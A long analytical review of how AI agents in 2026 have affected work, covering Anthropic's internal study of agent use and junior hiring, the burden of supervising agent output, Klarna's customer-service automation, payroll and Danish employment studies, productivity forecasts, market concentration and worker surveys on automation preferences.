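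The extra code also strained systems that Anthropic had set up for human programmers. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, reports that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day by September. Git, the program nearly all software teams use to track changes, could not handle that volume, and seven people spent five months moving the company's code to a replacement they had built.

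### Fewer juniors

Juniors made up 27 per cent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9 per cent by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. According to Park, the junior share hardly changed in the non-technical departments.

The number of juniors hired fell by less than these shares suggest, if it fell at all. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring kept growing. If technical hiring had also tripled, the company would have hired exactly as many juniors as before.

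AI at least partly explains Anthropic's shift away from junior staff. The teams that used Claude most were the first to talk of needing fewer juniors, in January 2026, and by April engineering and research had given junior posts a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three machine-learning managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people, as did one in five managers of software engineers. A majority of managers said AI had changed the skills they looked for. In their notes, interviewers gave more weight to judgement and independence, and less to specialist knowledge. Co-founder Jack Clark says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater". A company that has become rich and famous can also attract experienced people who would once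 have turned it down, which would reduce the junior share even without agents.

People already at Anthropic have done better. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a team that wrote short pieces of text for the company's website until AI took over that work, and then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year's service were 50 per cent more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. Wilmers and colleagues list such moves among the company's protections for staff, which also include shares in the company and a system for spotting jobs at risk. They concede that these protections do not help junior workers whom Anthropic never hires.

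Anthropic sells the product it is studying. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock-market listing. A story about agents working six times as many hours as staff appeals to investors, even if it worries graduates. Anthropic published charts and totals without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The most believable findings are the ones unflattering to the product, such as the time agents spend doing nothing.

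### Agents waiting for people

Agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law applies directly, because an infinitely fast model would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, while a model that never had to wait would make it five times as fast. An employer who cared only about speed would therefore gain more from removing the person than from buying a better model.

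The figure exaggerates the problem, though. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that measuring by the clock counts a person who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck. An idle agent also costs very little, and its user may be busy with five other agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

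The amount of text is a more serious difficulty. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees in each department would need to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results:

| Department | Reading time per person | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
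| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

An engineer could not read all of this text in a week, even without sleeping. Much of it is probably not worth reading, but agents are not much help in picking out the parts that matter. One engineer compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger.

Employees have responded by spending more of their time with Claude on what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions, and to 29 per cent in the infrastructure group. Bot Mutiny gives the 22 per cent as a share of employees' time, but the figure comes from running an automatic classifier on 2,000 one-line chat summaries,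 so it does not measure working hours. Some employees have tried to automate the meta-work too, for example with an agent that sorts requests from all the other agents.

The median employee's time in meetings also rose by 20 per cent in a year, and by 16 per cent among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Growth explains some of this, but Wilmers and colleagues think engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion.

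The same shortage of attention appears outside large companies. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, describes having more than 50 agent threads open on some days. This was productive and enjoyable for a couple of months, but then became so tiring that by the end of the week even a strategy game was too much effort. Jozefiak now wants to rebuild the work around making decisions.

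### Google's engineers, and two rewrites

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people remain involved in most code changes, even where AI writes most of the code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 per cent of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute, while about one in eight needed neither. The figure does not show how much people did, because "steer" could cover anything from an hour of close direction to a single correction. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, which is a reason not to interpret Anthropic's fivefold rise in commits as a fivefold rise in useful work.

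In each of two large projects in 2026, one engineer supervised work that would once have occupied a team. Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was converted to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the conversion took one engineer, supervising Claude, 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that one engineer drove most of that work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

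Nobody could have read Bun's new code as it appeared. Reading a day's share at one line a second, which is far too fast to understand anything difficult, would take more than 13 hours. GitHub's engineer had less to read each day, about two hours' worth at the same speed, and had colleagues to help.

Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. An engineer can run both on the same input and investigate any differences, without reading every line. People had made most of the planning decisions years earlier, when they designed the original. Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies also had a commercial reason to publicise a success. The speed of these projects is a poor guide to how fast one engineer could supervise agents building something new.

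### What Anthropic's customers did

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. The researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make them representative (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026).

Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, adds that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who left. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an agent started checking documents against its approval rules. Another decided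 it could manage without junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with Claude's help.

These answers depend on managers' guesses about how many people they would have hired without AI, and managers find it easier to tell a supplier about a post they never filled than about a person they dismissed. The count of eliminated positions also leaves out people employed by other firms. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, nine of the companies had cut outsourced work in areas such as software, customer service and law. Some of their contractors' employees may well have lost jobs that the study doesn't count.

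Most of the gains went to employers. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 per cent raised the company's output and 19 per cent cut its costs, while 7 per cent directly helped employees. Only 1 per cent gave them more rest. One executive found that staff would not admit AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. At another company, AI reports on workloads and error rates let supervisors immediately ask people why they had slowed down. Brynjolfsson worried that workers would lose bargaining power once their knowledge was in a machine. Workers can keep some of that power by hiding time-saving methods, but closer monitoring makes this harder.

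Some employees passed the work of checking to others, which the interviewees called a "Claude grenade." A heavy user sends colleagues seven pages of instructions that took seconds to generate, and the colleagues have to work out what they mean. The sender looks more productive, but the company as a whole may not be. At another firm, the chief investment officer found that an AI's financial forecasts relied on outdated assumptions.

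The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of this approach as moving people towards tasks "that AI can’t yet accomplish". That fits Gans's argument that AI pays only where companies reorganise, and it keeps people useful. But a company that does this will have to reorganise jobs again whenever the models improve. Engineers in Anthropic's 2025 study had already described the boundary of what they would delegate as a moving target.

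### Klarna changes its mind

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, went further than most and then partly retreated. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. By Klarna's estimate, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time human agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and came back with the same problem 25 per cent less often. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in December that AI could already do all the jobs people do, and that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier.

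In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it organised customer service, and that this had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again for a trial in which they would answer customers from home and choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. A month later, he described human service as something for valued customers, comparing it to hand-sewn clothes that people pay more for.

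Klarna kept the assistant throughout. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. That month, the Guardian reported that Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mostly because the company did not replace people who left. Klarna therefore entered 2026 with more automation than when it first publicized the assistant, along with a promise of human help for customers who want it.

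This looks at least partly like the so-so automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo described. The assistant saved money immediately, but the decline in service took longer to show up, and customers bore some of the harm. Klarna corrected the mistake because its customers could complain or leave, and a company whose customers had no alternative would have had less reason to do so.

The employees who stayed at Klarna did well, with average pay rising from $126,000 to $203,000, according to the Guardian. But multiplying pay by headcount suggests that the total wage bill fell by about 15 per cent while revenue doubled. Outside contractors handled much of Klarna's customer service, and their losses are in addition to that fall.

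### Controlling work that nobody has time to read

An engineer with 424 hours of reading a week can still direct her agents, because she can set a goal without reading anything. She can also reverse their work if she kept a copy of the old code. Interrupting or correcting the agents is harder, because she first has to know that something is wrong.

Reading a random sample is much more likely to catch a fault that recurs often than one that appears once. Suppose she spends ten hours a week reading, which covers about 2.4 per cent of the output. If an agent wrongly rounds refunds down in 100 places, she has about a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If it does so in 30 places, her chance is about even. If a single line lets strangers read private files, she has a 2.4 per cent chance of seeing it. She would do better to read all the code that handles passwords and payments and let tests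 cover most of the rest, but she has to know which code is risky.

Having a person approve every action is not a good substitute, because it leads to the approval fatigue that Osmani described. Neely warns that this fatigue may never show up in a compliance report. Neely recommends a short list of agent actions that always require a human decision, along with checks by a different system.

Shneiderman's prediction therefore holds where people can test and reverse the work, as in a rewrite of an existing program. When people have to read the work to judge it, they have less control over each piece as output per person rises, however good the display and stop button are.

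Researchers who study automation met this problem long before language models. Hochstein traces it to cognitive systems engineering, a field that developed in the early 1980s around computer control of dangerous machinery. Its main finding was that automation changes people's work and often creates new kinds of it, rather than just reducing it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the better the automation, the less practice operators get for the rare moments when they have to take over, which are usually the hardest part of the job.

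Engineers in Anthropic's 2025 study had the same worry, which the company called the "paradox of supervision". They needed programming skill to supervise Claude, but they were losing practice because Claude did the programming. Some deliberately solved problems without it from time to time. The problem is harder for juniors, who have not yet acquired the skill. Hochstein notes that if companies stop hiring juniors, there will eventually be no senior engineers to do the supervising. One law firm in *Working with AI* has juniors and experienced lawyers review the AI's first drafts together, so the juniors can learn what to question. This takes up the time of the firm's most expensive people, and a competitor could save the money and later hire the lawyers the firm had trained.

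Whether supervising agents counts as augmentation depends on how broadly one defines the task. An engineer who supervises five agents has automated the writing of code. But she is still building the product, and can build more of it than before, so at that level the agents augment her work. This holds only as long as her decisions affect the result. If she approves everything without reading it, the company has automated the larger task too, even though it still employs her.

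A junior developer who would once have written the code that agents now write has no larger task for the agents to augment. Acemoglu and Restrepo doubted that jobs monitoring machines would replace the jobs that machines took, and Anthropic's experience gives their doubt some support. Supervising agents is new work for people, but each person can supervise several agents, the company prefers to give the work to experienced staff, and some of those staff are already trying to hand it to another agent.

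## Employment and market statistics

Payroll records should show whether other employers are hiring fewer juniors, as Anthropic has. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with more than 26 million American workers. The latest revision follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study in effect tests Brynjolfsson's own argument in "The Turing Trap" that AI which replaces people is worse for workers than AI which assists them.

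### Young workers in exposed jobs

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help people do in half the time. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

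Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of a general loss of jobs.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell across occupations, at least as much in exposed ones as in others. Anthropic's customers similarly described posts they had never filled.

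Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index's classification of conversations to separate automation from augmentation. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 per cent weaker in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, after controlling for augmentation and overall use. The effect shrank steadily with age. A higher augmentation score made no clear difference to employment among the young, but was associated with about 2 per cent more employment among people aged 41 to 49.

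This is the best statistical support for the critics' claim that the distinction matters to workers. It depends on one company's users and on Claude's classification of which conversations count as automation, but the automation result barely changed when the researchers switched from early-2025 data to later data that includes business traffic. The augmentation result is weaker than it sounds because it shows no gain for the people who most need a first job.

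### Other explanations for the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) raised the rate increases as a possible cause of the fall in hiring. Others have pointed to remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners, and to the schooling that young people missed during the pandemic. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after the researchers adjusted for each of these factors. It uses data from firms with records since 2018.

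| Differences between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (could be chance) |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes no difference to the results in the table, partly because the most sensitive jobs, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and started to fall, which is a better reason to doubt that interest rates explain it.

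Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since allowing for it halves the gap. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic left new graduates less prepared for work. But language models may be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect and the larger figure is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two as a range. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, where problems specific to graduates cannot explain it. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found something similar when they ranked occupations by how much their exposure grew as models improved. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, employment fell by about 15 per cent in the top quarter of occupations and rose by about 2 per cent in the bottom quarter.

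Exposed occupations also had a hiring boom during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by about November 2022. Relative employment then fell another 17 points, to below its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal can explain less than half of the total decline and little of the decline after ChatGPT's release.

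The payroll study still has two weaknesses. Earlier versions emphasised a comparison of jobs within the same firm and month, which removes any shock that hits a whole company. That comparison still points to a decline for young workers, but its precision varies between samples and it is sensitive to changes in data processing. The current version leads with a simpler comparison, which cannot rule out such shocks. The sample also isn't typical of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. The 19 per cent figure is therefore more believable for office jobs than for all young Americans.

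Similar declines in young people's employment before generative AI are another reason for caution. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) studied what happened after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 in the industries that are now most exposed to AI. They compared young workers with older ones, and these industries with others. On this measure, young people's employment fell by about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession, 18 per cent after the 2008–09 recession and 16 per cent recently. Generative AI cannot have caused the earlier declines, so an ordinary downturn can produce a gap this large. But older workers in the same industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas recently their employment has held up. A separate estimate from household surveys dropped from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent when Meng and Chen changed how they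 combined the data.

Some results depend more than others on how exposure to AI is measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a fall in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs with all five alternative measures they tried. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a study of unemployment at all ages that also used five measures. Three showed no detectable difference between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

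These findings are good evidence that exposed occupations have become harder for young people to enter. AI is a likely cause of part of the change, because other explanations have not fully accounted for the gap and it closely follows automation, but nobody has established how much of the change is due to AI.

### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examines use directly by linking surveys of AI adoption to Denmark's official records of everyone's pay and hours. It covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations including software development, customer support and teaching. It compares people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

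In Denmark, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours by December 2024, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but it is not decisive. Firms might hire fewer juniors because they expect to use AI later, and about 40 per cent of workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots had used them at work anyway.

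A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), found a substantial effect on employment at firms that first used AI in 2023. Relative to firms without AI, their employment was 6 per cent below its earlier path after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. They hired fewer people but laid off no more than before. The shortfall was 25 per cent in exposed occupations and 7 per cent in the rest.

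All of the decline in total employment came from AI adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Larger adopters kept their total employment on trend but moved jobs out of exposed occupations. The small adopters employ too few people to affect the national figures, and adoption explains only about a quarter of the weaker employment in AI-exposed industries.

The two studies overlap in time, so newer data alone cannot explain why their results differ. They define adoption differently, and the firms that Bonin and colleagues followed adopted AI early and by choice. A small company that had already decided to stop growing might buy AI to help it manage with its current staff. AI would then have made the decision easier to carry out without causing it.

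### Unemployment and layoffs

AI has not visibly raised unemployment, the most obvious sign of harm. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic compared American workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with the 30 per cent whose jobs had no measurable exposure. Its measure of exposure gives more weight to tasks that people already use Claude to automate. The difference in unemployment between the two groups had hardly changed since late 2022, and the method should detect a change of about one percentage point.

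Young people who never find a first job can be missing from such a comparison, because they have no previous occupation to report. Anthropic therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Their rate of entry into exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated the analysis in July 2026 and still found no relative rise in unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that this finding is in tension with warnings from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025 Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, a period that does not end until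 2030.

American unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. People who are not looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a low rate could conceal young people who have given up. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked for this by adding graduates who said they wanted a job but were not looking. Even then, they found no significant rise in the summer of 2026.

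*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count excludes hiring freezes and decisions not to replace workers who leave, which seem to be the main ways firms adjust. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but found convenient to blame on AI. Monthly counts depend heavily on what employers choose to announce. Another firm's count reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and had dropped to 1,265 by October.

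Goldman also estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month. Construction connected with data centres employed 319,000 more people than its usual trend predicted, but those jobs last only as long as the building work, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get one. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects what economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" market to continue for another year.

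Call centres are one industry in which total employment has fallen. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who left call-centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

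### Pay and labour's share of income

Brynjolfsson's warning about bargaining power concerns pay as well as jobs, but pay has changed much less. In the ADP data, average base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations. Because a firm can raise its average pay just by not hiring beginners, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed people who stayed with the same employer. Their pay, after inflation, had grown somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations. Older people starting new jobs in those occupations got slightly larger increases than elsewhere. These differences are small, but roughly fit a situation in which employers value experience more and feel less need to pay to keep existing staff.

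Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so a loss of bargaining power could take years to show up in base pay. Freelancers negotiate pay for each job, and their earnings responded almost immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent four months after ChatGPT's release. It also cites research that found a 24 per cent rise in demand for freelance machine-learning programmers.

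Acemoglu and Restrepo's claim is about labour's share of income, which can fall even if nobody's pay does. By late 2025 the small Danish adopters, for example, employed about 15 per cent fewer people than their earlier growth implied, at unchanged wages, so their wage bills were lower by about the same proportion. Labour's share of their income fell if they still produced as much as they would have done, but not if their output fell in proportion to their staff.

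Across the United States, hourly pay rose by 3 per cent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, according to Rainey. Unless output per hour also fell, wages probably made up a smaller share of what the country produced. But one year of high inflation could cause that even without AI. A proper test would compare labour's share of output in industries that use AI heavily with its share in other industries over several years, and the studies of jobs and pay are not a substitute for that comparison. So far the evidence fits a loss of opportunity for people trying to get hired better than a loss of bargaining power among people already employed.

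### Productivity and Acemoglu's forecast

In a much-quoted 2024 forecast, as Humlum and Vestergaard report it, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that firms will automate by the average saving on each. His more recent figures, 5 per cent of tasks and a gain of 0.55 per cent over the decade, imply an average saving of about 11 per cent.

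National statistics cannot confirm Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.07-point effect on productivity growth. Growth varies by much more than that from year to year, and statisticians often revise their estimates by more than that. A very large effect would prove him wrong, but the statistics cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

Company surveys are closer to Acemoglu's view than to predictions of a boom. In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. In Denmark, about half of the firms using AI said it had not yet been profitable. Lichtenberg reports that only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, though the share was above 60 per cent in computing and publishing.

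Yet it would not take much to exceed his forecast. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), an earlier version of their Danish study, found that chatbots saved users an average of 3 per cent of their time. Suppose that a quarter of all workers save that much, that wages make up 60 per cent of the economy's costs, and that workers use all the saved time equally productively. The gain would be 0.25 × 0.03 × 0.6, or 0.45 per cent, which is most of what Acemoglu expects in a decade. Agents that complete whole tasks should save more time than the chatbots of 2024 did. However, saved time is worth little if workers spend it on unnecessary tasks, such as writing extra reports.

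Spending on AI also makes productivity figures harder to interpret. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, equal to 2.1 per cent of national output. Building data centres adds to output now, whatever the computers eventually achieve, so this growth could be mistaken for a productivity gain from AI. The figures could also understate AI's effect on productivity, because companies pay to train staff and reorganise work before they see any return.

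Brynjolfsson predicted that new kinds of work and new products would be worth more than cheaper versions of old ones. There are small signs of new work. At Danish workplaces that did not promote chatbots, about 8 per cent of users had taken on new tasks because of the technology, compared with about 17 per cent where the employer did promote them. Some of these tasks involved checking AI output and writing rules for using AI. Such work is as much a burden of using AI as a benefit from it, and is very different from the new goods in the story of Daedalus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, which describe how people use AI on existing tasks, capture little of the value of new work and products. Company profits and job counts cannot yet show whether augmentation creates more of that value than automation does.

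### Concentration and its causes

The leading AI companies have become very large very quickly. The writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Goldman puts worldwide capital spending by AI-related companies at more than $1 trillion for the year, and few firms could contribute much to spending of that size.

Under the structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a trust elects most of the board. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Thousands of investors could therefore share the profits while having almost no say in what the company builds, which is close to what Siddarth and colleagues feared.

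They argued, however, that the pursuit of autonomy caused the concentration. The order of events counts against this, because the market was already concentrated when their main example was GPT-3, which completed text and could not act. The AI they preferred also had the same owners as the AI they criticised. GitHub Copilot, which they considered a partial alternative to autonomous AI, came from Microsoft and ran on an OpenAI model. AlphaFold, which they held up as an example for the field, came from Google's DeepMind.

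Training costs are enough to explain why a few large companies dominate the market. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover that, while one with a million customers needs $1,000. The calculation is the same whether the model suggests lines of code or works alone, and often the same model does both. If a government had banned agents in 2022, a few large companies would probably still have dominated the market for copilots.

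Siddarth and colleagues could reply that laboratories trained expensive general models only because they wanted machines that could work without people. With a different goal, the laboratories might have built many smaller systems with help from far more people. Nobody can test this, but general models also turned out to be better assistants, so a company that cared only about augmentation would have had a commercial reason to build them.

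Autonomy may still make market concentration worse. Agents use a lot of computing power after training, so ownership of data centres matters more as people delegate more work to them. In OpenAI's logs, the company's coding agent produced most of the text that business users received, though only a minority of them used it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, work against market concentration. The best come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading models. If the lag is six months and METR is right that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the leading models can handle tasks about three times as long. That is a big advantage on the hardest work, but almost none on tasks that open-weight models can also finish. An online shop that needs help with its discount codes can choose among many suppliers, so the leading companies can charge high prices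 only for work the free models cannot do yet. The shop would still have to rent computers to run a free model, probably from another large company.

Larger companies seem more likely to adopt AI. This was true of Danish firms, and more than half of American workplaces with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in its use has slowed among those with fewer than ten. If AI turns out to be as valuable as its sellers hope, small businesses that are slow to adopt it could lose customers. But they can buy monthly access to the same models without a research department or a data centre, so this gap should be easier to close than the one between the AI laboratories and everyone else.

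## Surveys: what workers want from AI

The economists blamed the move towards autonomy partly on incentives that favour replacing workers. A simpler explanation would be that workers wanted to hand over their work. Gwern expected buyers to prefer results to advice, but employers often buy workplace software, and they may not want what the workers who use it want. Several surveys have asked workers directly what they want from AI.

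### Which tasks workers would hand over

The most detailed survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, 2025), asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database and included only those that people can do on a computer and do at least once a month. The survey ran from January to May 2025, when agents were only beginning to reach most workplaces.

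Each worker first described their job aloud, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they said how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They answered these questions before rating how much they wanted AI to do the task completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46 per cent of tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. People who wanted automation usually wanted it to free up time for more valuable work. Workers wanted it somewhat less for tasks they enjoyed and for those where they feared for their jobs.

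Many workers seem to want AI to automate the chores around their work more than the work itself. The tasks they most wanted to give up included scheduling clients' appointments, correcting payroll errors and backing up websites, while those they most wanted to keep included writing articles, designing layouts and tracing lost luggage. In arts, design and media, only 17 per cent of tasks got a positive rating for automation. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added "No content creation".

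### The Human Agency Scale

The survey also asked how much a person would need to be involved in each task. For this, Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: the AI does the task entirely by itself.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
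- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The paper treats levels H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

A panel of 52 AI researchers and engineers used the same scale to rate what was feasible, with at least two assessing each task. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same amount for 27 per cent, and less for the remaining quarter. Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than the technology requires.

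The wording of the question makes that conclusion less secure. Workers rated how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively, not how much they would like. Someone who distrusts AI might choose H4 for a task they would gladly give up. Among the 28 per cent of workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy or abilities, while 23 per cent feared for their jobs. Some of the apparent wish for partnership could therefore disappear as AI becomes more reliable.

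H3 also describes an unusually good result. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Workers who chose H3 may have hoped for a partnership that would be hard to achieve.

The experts' ratings have dated quickly. They considered continuous human involvement essential for most of mathematicians' tasks, and one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". About eighteen months later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In other respects, the experts may have overestimated AI. They rated its ability as high for about three-quarters of the tasks, yet later in 2025 agents could complete hardly any of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects were probably larger than most single tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

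### Whether start-ups build what workers want

Shao and colleagues combined workers' wishes with the experts' ratings to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers want automation | Experts think AI is capable | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | No | 12.6% |

They then used a language model to match each of 1,723 AI companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks of its intended users. Forty-one per cent of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers have little desire for automation. They call this a critical mismatch.

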